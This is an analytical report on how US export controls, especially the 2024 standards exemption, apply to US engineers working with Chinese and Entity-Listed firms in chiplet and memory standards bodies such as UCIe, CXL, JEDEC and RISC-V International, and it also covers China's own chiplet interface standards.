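Other members doubt that the engineer's proposed voltage limit will work. She can settle the argument by showing them the receiver circuit from her company's newest product. The exemption covers the circuit if it is AT-only, even if it is also a closely guarded trade secret. BIS looks at why an item is on the control list, which has little to do with the item's commercial value.

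If the circuit falls under 3E001, the exemption does not apply. Technology controlled for national security reasons generally needs a licence for China, whoever receives it, so asking the listed firm's employee to leave the call would not be enough. The engineer would also have to withhold the technology from the unlisted Chinese members, and perhaps from others.

Details of the manufacturing process are riskier to share than circuits. Since September 2024, BIS has had a separate entry, 3E905, for technology to develop or produce chips with gate-all-around transistors, the design that manufacturers use in their newest processes. Technology in that entry is controlled for more than anti-terrorism (AT) reasons. For older processes, the classification depends more on the chip.

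The limits on US persons are also most likely to matter here, because some listed firms, such as China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, run their own factories. If the engineer knows that her process details will help such a factory make advanced chips, section 744.6 may require a licence even if those details are AT-only and otherwise exempt.

She can make her case more safely by reporting measured error rates at different voltages without explaining how the circuit achieves them. For this she can rely on BIS's 2023 opinion that some performance data fall outside the EAR. Another safer option is for her company to publish the circuit before the meeting, if it is willing to let everyone have it.

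### Test chips at an interoperability event

After the standard is published, the consortium holds an event where members check that their chiplets work together. The engineer's company brings test chips and gives a few to the listed firm. This needs a licence because the exemption covers only technology and software, not chips. The requirement applies even though the chips are EAR99 or AT-only and the firm may lawfully receive a full explanation of their interface. BIS would presumably refuse a licence for a firm with an entry like Huawei's.

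At a plugfest for routers or phones, companies can avoid the problem by keeping possession of their own equipment and connecting it with a cable. But two chiplets have to be in the same package before they can exchange data, so someone has to take possession of both.

The listed firm could send its die to the US company, which would assemble the package, run the tests and report the results. The exemption would probably cover the report, which is technology. The US company could not then return the package, since it would contain the US die. A careful company would also ask where and how the listed firm had its die made, even for a small test die. In May 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier, BIS flagged the risk of export violations in using Huawei's Ascend chips, which are AI processors.

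The US company's test chips could still fall under the rules if they were made abroad. In June 2026 BIS fined Bosch about $36 million over sensors and automotive software that had gone from its German subsidiaries to Huawei or its affiliates. The plants that produced them used equipment that was a direct product of US technology or software, which was enough to require US licences. Much of the world's chipmaking equipment also depends on US technology.

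The companies could instead exchange software models of their interfaces and test the models against each other. A model is software, so the exemption can apply if the model is EAR99 or AT-only. But a simulation won't find every electrical fault, and a model accurate enough to find most of them may reveal much of the design.

### One-to-one help with a published standard

A month later, the listed firm's engineers ask for help because their chiplet fails to complete the start-up procedure. This time, no meeting or draft is involved. The engineer who answers can explain what the published text means, since information in a published standard is already outside the EAR. But diagnosing the fault usually requires more. She may have to disclose which settings her own chiplet tries first or how long it waits for a response, which her company has never published.

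As worded, section 734.10(b) allows a person to share AT-only or EAR99 information with a restricted firm in a one-to-one conversation about implementing a published standard. Implementation is a standards-related activity, the standard is published, and BIS sets no minimum number of participants. However, BIS warned in 2022 that a one-to-one conversation outside the standards activity would still need a licence. The 2024 wording makes more conversations part of that activity, but BIS has not drawn a line between implementing a standard and ordinary product engineering.

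The commenter who described plugfests offered a workable limit. In those sessions, two companies typically exchange only what each needs to find the cause of an incompatibility. By that measure, the engineer may help the listed firm's chiplet communicate with other chiplets, but should not help make it cheaper to produce or reduce its power use. The exemption itself contains no such limit, so a company might sell a listed firm a complete interface design, call the sale "implementing" the standard, and argue that the design is AT-only technology. BIS would probably object that the purpose was commercial and the standard incidental, so it would be unwise to test this reading with a large contract.

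The penalties for misjudging a customer can be severe. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty over unlicensed exports to a customer that BIS described as an alias of a listed Chinese military university, and its combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million. BIS said that Cadence had reason to know who the customer was. A company that relies on the exemption doesn't have to know who it is helping, but it could face penalties if the help turns out not to have been for a standard.

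Whether Section 744.6 applies is harder to decide here than for the contact layout. Helping a firm correct its design is fairly different from helping a factory make chips, but less so if the fault lies in manufacturing and the firm wants advice for its factory. At that point the engineer should stop and call a lawyer.

### The position in December 2026

BIS issued the exemption as an interim final rule, with comments due by 16 September 2024. It does not appear to have issued a final version. Miller & Chevalier list none among BIS's main actions from January 2025 to June 2026, and in its 2026 guidance the Linux Foundation still treats the July 2024 rule as the latest. This makes little practical difference, because an interim final rule binds companies in the same way as a final one. A greater concern for companies is that BIS can narrow the exemption without warning, since the Export Control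 Reform Act frees it from the usual duty to give notice and invite comments first.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a large rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, very probably left the exemption in section 734.10(b) unchanged. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, or to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It amends part 734, which contains the exemption, but BIS mentions no change to standards work in its summary, and none of the four changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concerns standards. One of the four is the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, and that may be why BIS had to amend part 734.

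The November rule could still affect standards work through test chips. Since January 2025, factories and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI processors unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in China or has a Chinese parent. An unlisted Chinese company that wants a foreign factory to make its test chiplets on an advanced process may therefore struggle to get them delivered, even if the chiplets contain little more than an interface.

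The Affiliates Rule, the suspended rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms, would have a wider effect if BIS brought it back. It counts indirect holdings, includes owners on BIS's list of military end users and some owners under Treasury sanctions, and adds their shares together. If one listed firm owned 30% of a chiplet start-up in Shanghai and another owned 25%, their combined 55% would bring the start-up under the rule, even if it was not on the Entity List and neither owner controlled it.

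The Affiliates Rule would not affect releases within the exemption, because they are outside the EAR whoever owns the recipient. The US engineer could still discuss contact layouts with the start-up. However, her company would need a licence to give the start-up EAR99 or AT-only test chips, or to share EAR99 or AT-only technology with it for a private project or a standard that nobody intends to publish. Today it ordinarily needs no licence for any of these. The rule would affect technology under 3E001 less, because that technology generally needs a licence for China already.

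BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule during trade talks between the United States and China. In November 2026, it extended the suspension by two months without considering the public comments on the rule, which it left for future rulemaking. If the suspension lapses on 10 January 2027, a consortium that runs test events will need to know its members' owners as well as their names.

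## Chinese members of the UCIe Consortium

The UCIe Consortium has had a Chinese company on its board since the summer of 2022. In August 2025, about a fifth of the companies on its member list were based in or owned from mainland China. Huawei was not on the list, but its US research subsidiary, Futurewei, was.

### Ten founders and five versions

Ten companies launched the consortium in March 2022. AIwire's *Industry Heavyweights Launch UCIe Consortium to Drive Chiplet Interconnect Standard* (2022) lists them as AMD, Arm, Google Cloud, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Samsung and two Taiwanese companies, the packaging firm ASE and the contract chipmaker TSMC. None was from mainland China, and Nvidia was not among them. By the start of August the consortium had incorporated in Delaware and elected Nvidia and Alibaba to its board. Trader pointed out that Amazon, which designs its own server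 processors, was not a member, and it is still absent from the 2025 list.

The founders had ratified version 1.0 by the launch, although a timeline in the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Update* (2025) seems to date its release to June 2022. Versions 1.1, 2.0 and 3.0 followed in August 2023, August 2024 and August 2025. The consortium released version 4.0 on 12 November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*.

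Every version of UCIe so far is backward compatible with earlier ones. If the consortium expelled a Chinese member, that company could keep building to the version it already had, and its chiplets should in principle still connect to newer ones at the older speeds.

### Alibaba's seat

Promoters, the top-tier members, may each appoint one director, according to Siviq, a website that reproduces material from the consortium's 2022 tax filing. The UCIe Consortium's *Participation Agreement* set a Promoter's first-year fee at $50,000. Alibaba's director is Jian Chen of Alibaba Cloud. He also signed the company's statement of support for version 1.1, where the consortium listed him as chief architect of cloud server infrastructure.

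In March 2026, the UCIe Consortium's *Board Representatives* page still listed him. The board had the same twelve companies as in August 2022.

It is less certain that Alibaba kept its place through the rest of 2026. Debendra Das Sharma, the Intel engineer who chairs the consortium, told Trader in 2022 that the line-up was fixed for four years, which would have ended around the middle of 2026. *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2024) describes an election every year, when the terms of half the board end. The two accounts are consistent if elections started only after the first four years, in which case there may have been one since March.

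Alibaba probably still has its seat. The same Samsung executive was the consortium's president in March and November 2026, which suggests some continuity in the leadership, and Alibaba had already kept its seat through four years in which the US greatly tightened its controls on China's chip industry.

The board seat gives Alibaba a part in running the consortium as well as in drafting the standard. The board can change the fees, for example, and it decides which trade shows and industry events members have a right to attend. Alibaba has only one of the twelve directors, so it can't decide much on its own.

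### What outsiders may read and what members sign

Anyone can request any version of the specification, including 4.0, through the UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* page. To get the first version, readers had to accept an agreement, published as the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Specification 1.0* (2022). The agreement allowed a company and its affiliates to use the text only for internal, non-commercial evaluation. A non-member that built a UCIe chiplet did so "at its own risk".

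The same agreement let the consortium use, free of charge, any comments readers sent in. An outsider such as Huawei could therefore have read version 1.0 and proposed changes to it.

Contributors and Adopters both get patent protection, which Das Sharma describes in identical words for the two tiers. A small Chinese design firm can apparently get this protection by buying the cheapest membership, without attending any meetings.

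BIS would probably treat the text as "published" in the sense that the standards exemption requires, although the limit to internal use raises a small doubt. The evaluation agreement does not require companies to keep the text confidential, and the consortium offered it to any company that accepted the terms.

Neither the evaluation agreement nor the participation agreement mentions export controls. An applicant gives its name, address, website and contact details. The form has no questions about who owns the company or whether it is on the Entity List. The consortium must countersign before membership takes effect, so it can reject an applicant, but it would have to look up the owners itself.

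A rule on listed firms could still exist elsewhere. Members promise to follow the bylaws, the intellectual property policy, the antitrust policy and any policy the consortium adopts later, so the consortium could add such a rule without asking anyone to sign a new agreement. According to Siviq's copy of the tax filing, the public can request the governing documents in writing. US export law binds the consortium and its US members whatever those documents contain.

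### Twenty-seven companies and Futurewei

The consortium's August 2025 slides give its membership as "140+" and list 144 names. Das Sharma's August 2024 slides list the same 144 names under the heading "130+". The 2025 list therefore seems to be the 2024 list with a new heading, and it may omit companies that joined in between or include some that had left. The consortium's press release for UCIe 3.0, also from August 2025, gave a total of more than 150.

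At least 27 of the 144 companies are based in mainland China. Including Futurewei, a Chinese-owned US company, the total is 28, or 19%. The slides don't list countries or owners, so the count depends on outside knowledge, and a few small companies are hard to place. ECARX, a car-technology firm linked to the Chinese carmaker Geely, is listed in New York and could be counted differently. The count excludes Taiwanese companies.

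| Main business | Members based in mainland China |
|---|---|
| Cloud and internet | Alibaba, Douyin Vision |
| Memory | ChangXin Memory Technologies, Xi'an UniIC, Zhejiang Zentel |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics |
| Processors and phone chips | Zhaoxin, Unisoc, Sanechips, EVAS Intelligence |
| Servers | xFusion |
| Interface designs and other reusable circuits | VeriSilicon, Innosilicon, Kiwimoore, Akrostar, KNiulink, M Square, Nuclei |
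| Design software and testing | UniVista, Xpeedic, Physim, Semitronix |
| Car electronics | ECARX, Huixi |
| Other | Atron, Beijing Henghuizhixun |

The largest group is companies that sell ready-made circuit designs to chipmakers. A Chinese processor company that wants a UCIe interface may therefore be able to buy one in China instead of from Synopsys or Cadence, the two big US suppliers. This could matter most to a listed firm, because a US supplier would normally need a licence to sell it an unpublished design. A Chinese supplier might not need one if its design neither contained US technology nor was a product of it.

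JCET and Tongfu could then package the finished dies, and ChangXin makes memory. The main gap is in manufacturing the processor dies. Neither SMIC nor any other contract chipmaker from mainland China is on the list.

The list also doesn't give each member's tier. Alibaba is a Promoter, but any of the others could be a Contributor, with engineers in the working groups, or merely an Adopter. In August 2022, Trader counted about 40 Contributors across the consortium. The 28 names are good evidence that Chinese companies are interested in using UCIe, but without the tiers they are poor evidence that those companies influence the specification.

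Several of China's best-known designers of AI chips are missing, including Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads. BIS put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022 and the other two in October 2023. The listings may have kept them out, but Biren and Moore Threads had more than a year to join after the consortium incorporated and before they were listed. Either they did not want to, or they joined and left before August 2024.

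### Two US lists that are easy to confuse

Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies. Unlike the Entity List, this list creates no export licence requirement, and its main legal effect is on the Defense Department's purchasing. A US engineer may ordinarily share EAR99 or AT-only technology with a company that is only on the Pentagon's list, although her employer should treat the listing as a reason to check whether BIS's separate controls on military users apply.

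ChangXin shows how the two lists can differ. In December 2024, BIS added a large group of Chinese chip organisations to the Entity List but left out ChangXin. The Pentagon added the company to its own list the following month.

Two other members have present or former owners that have been subject to US controls. Sanechips belongs to the telecoms company ZTE, which BIS placed on the Entity List in 2016 and removed in 2017. The server maker xFusion was part of Huawei until Huawei sold it in 2021. These ownership ties don't establish whether either member is itself on a US list, because BIS and the Pentagon each name companies individually.

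The consortium's slides include no information about either list, so membership is no evidence that a company is absent from both. A member may also be only one company in a larger group. For example, the Innosilicon member is the Wuhan company, and the Unisoc member is the Shanghai company. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an Entity List entry for a parent or sister company would not automatically cover these members.

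If BIS listed one of the 27, the participation agreement would not end its membership. Other members could keep discussing the standard with it within the limits of the standards exemption, but they could no longer send it test chips without a licence. An addition to the Pentagon's list would not restrict either activity. Some US members, especially those that sell to the US military, might still press the consortium to act.

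### Futurewei's legal position

Futurewei Technologies has its offices in San Jose, California. Huawei called it "Huawei's American subsidiary" in a 2022 publication, and a public relations firm working for Futurewei declared in a 2023 filing with the US government that Huawei owned it outright. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, included both descriptions in a letter to Futurewei. In a 2025 filing, another firm used the looser word "affiliate" but still named Huawei as the ultimate beneficiary.

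Neither Huawei nor its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, is on the consortium's member list. Futurewei is therefore the only listed member through which Huawei clearly takes part in UCIe.

The Entity List is for foreign organisations, and the Huawei affiliates that BIS added in 2019 were all outside the United States. Futurewei is a US company, so those entries do not cover it. If the engineer from the earlier examples explains her receiver circuit to a Futurewei colleague across a table in California, she has generally exported nothing. (The main exception is a deemed export of more tightly controlled technology to a foreign employee.)

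The restriction applies when Futurewei passes the information to Huawei, its parent. The committee notes that Huawei's listing effectively stopped Futurewei from transferring its research to Huawei without a licence. The committee also writes that the Commerce Department has refused such licences since the listing, but its example, a refusal over high-speed data-transfer technology, comes from a Wall Street Journal article of January 2019, four months before the listing. The Commerce Department was evidently already controlling some of Futurewei's transfers by then.

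Under the standards exemption, Futurewei may now pass the engineer's explanation to Huawei without a licence if the circuit is EAR99 or AT-only and the purpose is work on UCIe. It cannot pass on the same explanation to help Huawei with an unrelated private design. This limit is hard to enforce inside one corporate group, where the engineers who work on the standard may sit near those who design the products. A US company could also be liable for helping if it knew its information was going to Huawei for an unrelated private design.

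What Futurewei could pass on to Huawei depends on its membership tier. If it is only an Adopter, it receives nothing that Huawei cannot request itself.

Patents may be a better reason for Huawei to want the membership. The participation agreement binds the company that signs it and that company's affiliates, as the bylaws define them. Most consortia define affiliates as companies under common control, and under that definition Futurewei's signature would also bind Huawei and HiSilicon. Huawei would then have to make the agreement's patent promises to the other members, and might receive theirs in return. If the bylaws define affiliates more narrowly, Huawei would build to the standard at its own risk, like any outsider.

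### The House committee's letter

The committee sent its letter on 14 September 2025, signed by its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. In the letter, which did not mention UCIe, the committee accused Futurewei of the "capture of critical standards organizations" on Beijing's behalf. It gave the company two weeks to answer 17 requests for information, including requests about its funding, its governance and any semiconductor work it had done for Huawei since 2020.

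The committee's main example from standards work is New IP, a Huawei proposal to redesign the basic protocols of the internet. Critics said the design would make surveillance and censorship easier. Futurewei's chief scientist chaired the group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in which Huawei advanced the proposal between 2018 and 2020. The example shows that Futurewei staff have used senior positions to support Huawei's plans, but the ITU's study groups still rejected New IP in 2020. The committee argues that parts of the proposal have come back under other names, but the two documents it cites came from Chinese companies other than Huawei, one of them China Unicom.

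The committee also suggests that Futurewei steps in where Huawei has become unwelcome. Futurewei joined the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the open internet, when Huawei disappeared from its member list in February 2020. But Futurewei is not always a replacement, since the committee reports that both companies belong separately to bodies within the Linux Foundation. There is no sign that Huawei was ever a member of the UCIe Consortium.

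The most worrying allegation for a consortium with closed meetings is in a 2018 civil complaint. According to the complaint, Facebook had barred Huawei from a private telecommunications summit, and Futurewei told employees to register under false US company names so they could attend and report back to China. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and UCIe's situation is different because Futurewei is a member under its own name and other companies can decide what to say in front of it.

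In 2020 federal prosecutors charged Futurewei, Huawei and another Huawei subsidiary with racketeering conspiracy and with conspiring to steal trade secrets from six US companies. Huawei pleaded not guilty. In April of that year the US Air Force suspended Futurewei, which bars it from most federal contracts and financial assistance. Neither the charges nor the suspension prohibits a private consortium from accepting Futurewei's dues.

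Part of the letter concerns three buildings at Nvidia's campus in Santa Clara. Futurewei held the main lease on them for about a decade, with Nvidia as its subtenant, until Nvidia took over the site in 2024. The committee treats this arrangement as a possible intelligence risk but gives no example of anything Futurewei learned there. If the concern is access to Nvidia's engineers, a working group in which both companies discuss circuits would be a more direct route than a shared site, and the committee could usefully have asked about it.

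On its website, as quoted by the committee, Futurewei instead describes more than two decades of work on standards and a commitment to "open innovation". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more candid in 2019, when he called Futurewei "a special case", which according to the committee existed because US sanctions apply to work involving Americans. This supports the committee's view that Huawei set up the arrangement with US restrictions in mind, but it does not show that Huawei violated them.

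The consortium could remove Futurewei without waiting for Congress or BIS, if its bylaws allow it. Removal would end any access Huawei has to drafts through its subsidiary, but it could release Huawei from patent promises on future versions, if Futurewei's membership now binds Huawei to them.

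## Restricted firms in CXL, JEDEC and RISC-V International

Huawei has no seat of its own in the UCIe Consortium, but it helped found the CXL Consortium and is still a member. CXL is one of the protocols that UCIe carries. Huawei's current status in JEDEC, which sets the standards for the memory in AI accelerators, is unclear. RISC-V International, which maintains a free instruction set for processors, moved from the United States to Switzerland because members worried about US politics.

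### Huawei's place in CXL

A server's processor can ordinarily use only the memory attached to it, so one server may run short while another has memory to spare. CXL lets a processor read and write memory attached to another device, or draw on a pool that several servers share. It also keeps copies of data consistent, so if an accelerator changes a number that the processor has already copied, the processor gets the new value. Designers can send CXL traffic between separate chips or, over a UCIe link, between dies in one package.

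Intel developed CXL and donated it to a new consortium, which it announced with eight other companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, on 11 March 2019 (Shenoy 2019). BIS put Huawei on the Entity List two months later. Huawei was still a member when the consortium incorporated in the third quarter of that year. Knowlton's *Incorporation and Expanded Board of Directors Propel the CXL Consortium* names Huawei among the nine initial promoters and does not mention the listing.

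Huawei was still on the CXL Consortium's member list in July 2026. The list doesn't give membership levels, but Huawei probably has a seat on the board. The consortium's web pages from 2026 show directors from all eight other founders. They also show a director called Alex Umansky, with no employer listed and "Bio Coming" in place of a biography. Patent Leaderboard's *Alex Umansky* credits an inventor of that name in Israel with five Huawei patents. One of the inventor's patents, granted in 2018, is for a "memory aggregation device", which is close to what CXL does.

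This evidence is indirect. The inventor's most recent patent dates from January 2019, and he could have changed jobs since then, or be someone else. In April 2026, the CXL Consortium's *Meet the Directors* page listed ten directors and their companies. Huawei was not among them, but neither were Microsoft and Meta, so the list may have been incomplete.

The CXL Consortium's published statements of support for versions 2.0 and 4.0 include none from Huawei. Twelve board companies supplied statements for version 2.0 (CXL Consortium, 2024). Those for version 4.0 include statements from Alibaba, a Promoter, and the Chinese memory-interface company Montage, a Contributor (CXL Consortium, 2025). Little can be inferred from Huawei's absence, because IBM was also missing from the first set and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia from the second.

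If Huawei does have the seat, it helps govern a protocol that UCIe depends on, alongside some of the people who run UCIe. Debendra Das Sharma of Intel chairs both boards, and Jian Chen represents Alibaba on both.

### CXL's other Chinese members

The CXL member list has more than 200 names and includes several Chinese companies with a clear connection to the Entity List. BIS listed the flash memory maker Yangtze Memory in 2022, according to 7zi's *Top 7 China Memory Chip Companies 2025*. It listed a Tianjin company of the processor designer Phytium in 2021. The server maker IEIT Systems belongs to the Inspur group. BIS listed the group's parent in 2023 and several subsidiaries in 2025. As with UCIe, the legal question is whether BIS has listed the exact company that signed the membership agreement.

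ChangXin and ZTE are also members, as are Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX, three Chinese AI chip designers that are not on UCIe's list. Triad National Security, which runs the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, is a member too. But these companies don't necessarily meet, because most of what a member can see depends on its membership level.

As in UCIe, Contributors see drafts and Adopters see only final versions, according to the CXL Consortium's *Join CXL* page, but CXL gives its Adopters free patent protection. The consortium's *Member Level* pages list Enflame as an Adopter. Yangtze Memory is probably also an Adopter, because it appears in an alphabetical run of Adopters on the full list. If so, it has no more access to drafts than a non-member, and its main benefit is the patent protection.

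Anyone who accepts an agreement, including non-members, can get an evaluation copy of the final CXL 4.0 specification from the CXL Consortium's *CXL Specification* (2026) page.

### How CXL could justify Huawei's role

The CXL Consortium does not appear to have publicly explained how it reconciles Huawei's membership with US export rules. It is a Delaware nonprofit, so the rules bind the consortium as well as its US members.

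Its position was weakest between August 2019 and June 2020, when BIS's advisory opinion on closed working groups was in effect and CXL's groups were preparing version 2.0, which came out in November 2020. The US members may have obtained licences, kept Huawei out of some discussions, or decided that nothing they said about the protocol counted as controlled technology. Each would have been lawful if done properly, but there is no public record of which they chose.

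Since July 2024, the standards exemption has made Huawei's participation in CXL much easier to defend. CXL's members are writing a standard they intend to publish, and most of their work concerns the format and order of messages. That technology is likely to be classified as EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism (AT) reasons.

Other consortia have put their position in writing. Khronos, which writes graphics standards such as Vulkan, has a policy of treating its confidential information as subject to the EAR unless it is marked otherwise. It refuses applicants on the Entity List, except where it decides that other BIS rules affect their participation. The 2024 exemption is arguably such a rule, so Khronos could rely on it to admit a listed firm. CXL would lose little by publishing a similar policy, and its US members would then know what the consortium checks and what it leaves to them.

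### JEDEC and high-bandwidth memory

*JEDEC*, a page from the storage industry association SNIA, says that JEDEC's standards cover most of the memory in computers and phones, including ordinary DDR memory and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor in the same package and connects to it through very many wires. AI accelerators need HBM because they would otherwise spend much of their time waiting for data. JEDEC's HBM4 standard of April 2025 specifies 2,048 data lines per stack, each carrying up to 8 billion bits a second, for a total of about 2 terabytes a second.

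Huawei suspended its JEDEC membership in May 2019 and was back on the member list soon after, but it is not clear whether Huawei, Yangtze Memory or ChangXin is a member today. JEDEC does not appear to have a public policy on restricted firms. ChangXin has the most to gain from JEDEC's work on HBM, which consists mainly of DRAM, the type of memory ChangXin makes.

As of May 2024, JEDEC's *Global Standards for the Microelectronics Industry* page listed a benefit for its more than 300 member companies: access to "pre-publication materials and proposals that put them ahead of the competition". For example, JEDEC was adding a clock driver, a small chip that keeps signals in step at high speed, to some DDR5 memory modules. In a press release reproduced by Webull, JEDEC's president, John Kelly, said that module makers in JEDEC could already offer products using the new designs, while other makers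 would have to wait for JEDEC to publish the files.

Members also vote on proposals, with one vote per company, and the board votes after the committee has approved a standard, according to TechTarget. A vote can affect manufacturing costs. For HBM4, members agreed to raise the allowed stack height from 720 to about 775 micrometres, which let manufacturers put off a more difficult method of bonding the dies. A company that is behind in manufacturing would have good reason to vote for limits like that.

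Anyone can get a published JEDEC standard from the organization's website, in some cases for a fee. The HBM standard specifies what each contact does and how fast the signals must run. It doesn't explain how to thin, stack and bond a dozen or more dies without ruining too many of them, which is the harder part of making HBM.

### Why the exemption may not cover HBM drafts

The standards exemption is less useful for HBM than for CXL or UCIe. In December 2024 BIS added HBM to entry 3A090, the entry for AI accelerators. The control applies to stacks with more than 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre, and BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit. Technology "required" to reach that level falls under 3E001, which the exemption does not cover.

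BIS no longer uses data speed to decide which AI accelerators to control, but it does use it for HBM. Suppose a US engineer tells a JEDEC committee how her company would double the number of data lines without making the stack larger. This would provide more bandwidth from the same area, so a careful lawyer could well classify her explanation under 3E001. Her company would then generally need a licence to share it with any company in China, including ChangXin, even though ChangXin is not on the Entity List.

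Much of an HBM draft would be easier to share. The command order and stack-testing procedure have little to do with bandwidth per square millimetre, so they are probably AT-only or EAR99. The technology's origin also matters. Two of the three main HBM makers, Samsung and SK hynix, are Korean, and what their engineers develop in Korea may be outside the EAR altogether, unless it draws on US technology or they bring it to a meeting in the United States.

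BIS does not appear to have said how it would classify a draft memory standard, so US members would have to decide that themselves if Chinese memory makers attend the HBM meetings.

### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic operations a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers, and the binary code for each. Software written for an instruction set runs on any processor that follows it. Companies need a licence to design processors for the main alternatives, Arm's instruction set and the x86 set used by Intel and AMD, but anyone may use RISC-V free of charge. This makes RISC-V attractive to Chinese companies that fear losing access to US or British designs. RISC-V does not specify how dies connect, but a RISC-V processor can be one of the chiplets in a package.

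RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, began as a US foundation. In November 2019, six months after the US added Huawei to the Entity List, the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world had said they would be more comfortable if it were incorporated outside the US. The foundation completed its move to Switzerland in March 2020 and presented the move as reassurance for companies planning long-term investments.

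RISC-V International's regulations allow it to admit any person or entity that signs the membership agreement and accepts the association's rules and fees. In 2023, Huawei was in the top membership tier, premier, whose members could have a seat on the committee that steers the technical work. It is unclear whether Huawei is still a premier member.

RISC-V International's move to Switzerland changed less in law than it might seem. The EAR apply to the technology and the people who release it, so an American engineer who explains an unpublished circuit to Huawei has the same obligations whether the association is in Delaware or Zurich. The move does make it harder for the US government to order the association itself to do things such as expel a member.

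Working in public probably protects RISC-V International from US export controls more than being based in Switzerland does. Its groups develop specifications largely in public online, and anyone can comment on a draft before the association ratifies it. Public drafts count as "published" under the export rules, so members need the standards exemption only for private calls and emails.

### The proposals in Congress

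In October 2023, members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to restrict American work on RISC-V with China. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that China was using RISC-V to get around US dominance in chip design. Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. The following month, 18 lawmakers wrote to the Commerce Department asking how it would stop China from dominating the technology.

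The concern is that Americans and others improve an open technology for free, and restricted Chinese firms then build on the result. The House Select Committee on the CCP returned to this argument in its 2025 letter to Futurewei, citing OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system that Huawei started. The committee wrote that the open-source structure let Huawei's technology into markets that would otherwise have blocked it and gave Huawei free development work from programmers around the world. It pointed out that in October 2024 Huawei launched a version of its own system, HarmonyOS NEXT, that contained no Western code.

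Redmond replied that RISC-V was an open standard like Ethernet, and that governments had not restricted such standards this way before. She warned that companies would turn to separate, incompatible technologies. An executive at SiFive, a US company that designs RISC-V processors, compared the idea to barring Americans from working on the internet.

The critics are right that Chinese companies benefit, but a licence requirement would do little to change that. Huawei could keep using every specification already published, since nobody can withdraw them. It would lose American engineers' help on future versions, and those engineers would lose their say in them. A licence requirement might do more good if it covered finished high-performance processor designs, which take years to develop and which companies seldom give away. Many of those designs are unpublished and already subject to the EAR,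 so BIS could control them without restricting the instruction set.

Restricting work on the instruction set would also be legally awkward because the specifications are published. BIS would probably have to regulate what Americans do, as it does for chipmaking in China under section 744.6, and a rule against contributing to a public document would invite a free-speech challenge.

In April 2024 the Commerce Department told the lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks and had to avoid harming US companies that take part in international groups working on RISC-V. Three months later BIS issued the standards exemption, which does not exclude RISC-V. As of December 2026, neither Congress nor BIS appears to have adopted a restriction aimed at RISC-V.

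| Body | Legal seat | Listed firms present | Access to drafts | Public access to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXL Consortium | United States (Delaware) | Huawei, Yangtze Memory and possibly others | Promoters and Contributors | Free evaluation copy |
| JEDEC | United States (offices in Virginia) | Huawei in May 2019; unclear today | Members | Yes, sometimes for a fee |
| RISC-V International | Switzerland | Huawei in 2023; unclear today | Largely public | Free |

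## China's own chiplet interface standards

Since 2023, Chinese organisations have issued at least three standards for connecting dies in one package. The first, ACC 1.0, came from an industry league that wanted to use cheap domestic packaging. The second, T/CESA 1248-2023, is a group standard, meaning an association issued it. The third, GB/T 46280, is a national standard that came into force in March 2026, and its backers include Huawei's chip-design subsidiary HiSilicon. All three are voluntary. A chiplet that follows GB/T 46280 almost certainly cannot connect directly to one that follows UCIe, although a single circuit could probably support both.

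### The argument for a separate interface

Three months after UCIe's launch, Wang, Sha and Wang (2022), in *Interface technology and standardization in context of chiplet*, argued that China should write its own die-to-die standard for links between processors. They reasoned that no standard had yet become dominant, Chinese factories had limits of their own, and Chinese companies might not be able to buy foreign chiplets. For the link between a processor and its memory, they thought China should adopt the international HBM standard because it already existed and was advancing quickly.

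China would build on UCIe by keeping its division into layers and supporting the protocols that designers already used, but it would choose physical layers to suit its own materials and equipment. Chinese and foreign chiplets would then use many of the same messages but be unable to exchange the electrical signals that carry them.

Wang and colleagues recommended two kinds of link for the physical layer. A serial link sends data very fast over a few wires, and the receiver usually works out the timing from the data. A parallel link, such as UCIe, uses many wires and sends a clock signal alongside the data. Wang and colleagues preferred serial links of 32 to 112 gigabits a second for AI chips and graphics processors. For processors whose cores must keep their copies of data consistent, they preferred short parallel links, which have less delay.

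They accepted that rival standards might coexist for years, as HDMI and DisplayPort have done for screens. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of connecting mismatched chiplets. Someone whose laptop and monitor don't match can buy an adapter, but mismatched chiplets need another die inside the package, which somebody has to design, manufacture and power. The lead author had a commercial interest in the outcome, as the founder of JoinSilicon, a Nanjing chip company, and a specialist in interface circuits.

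### ACC 1.0 and domestic packaging

ACC stands for Advanced Cost-driven Chiplet Interface. The Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Core Technology in Xi'an, which has ties to Tsinghua University, led the drafting with the China Chiplet League, an industry group launched in September 2020. Drafting had begun by June 2022, when Wang and colleagues mentioned it. The Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao presented the standard at a conference in Xi'an in February 2023, according to *China's Fully Independent and Controllable Chiplet High-Speed Serial Port Standard*, a statement on a chip vendor's website.

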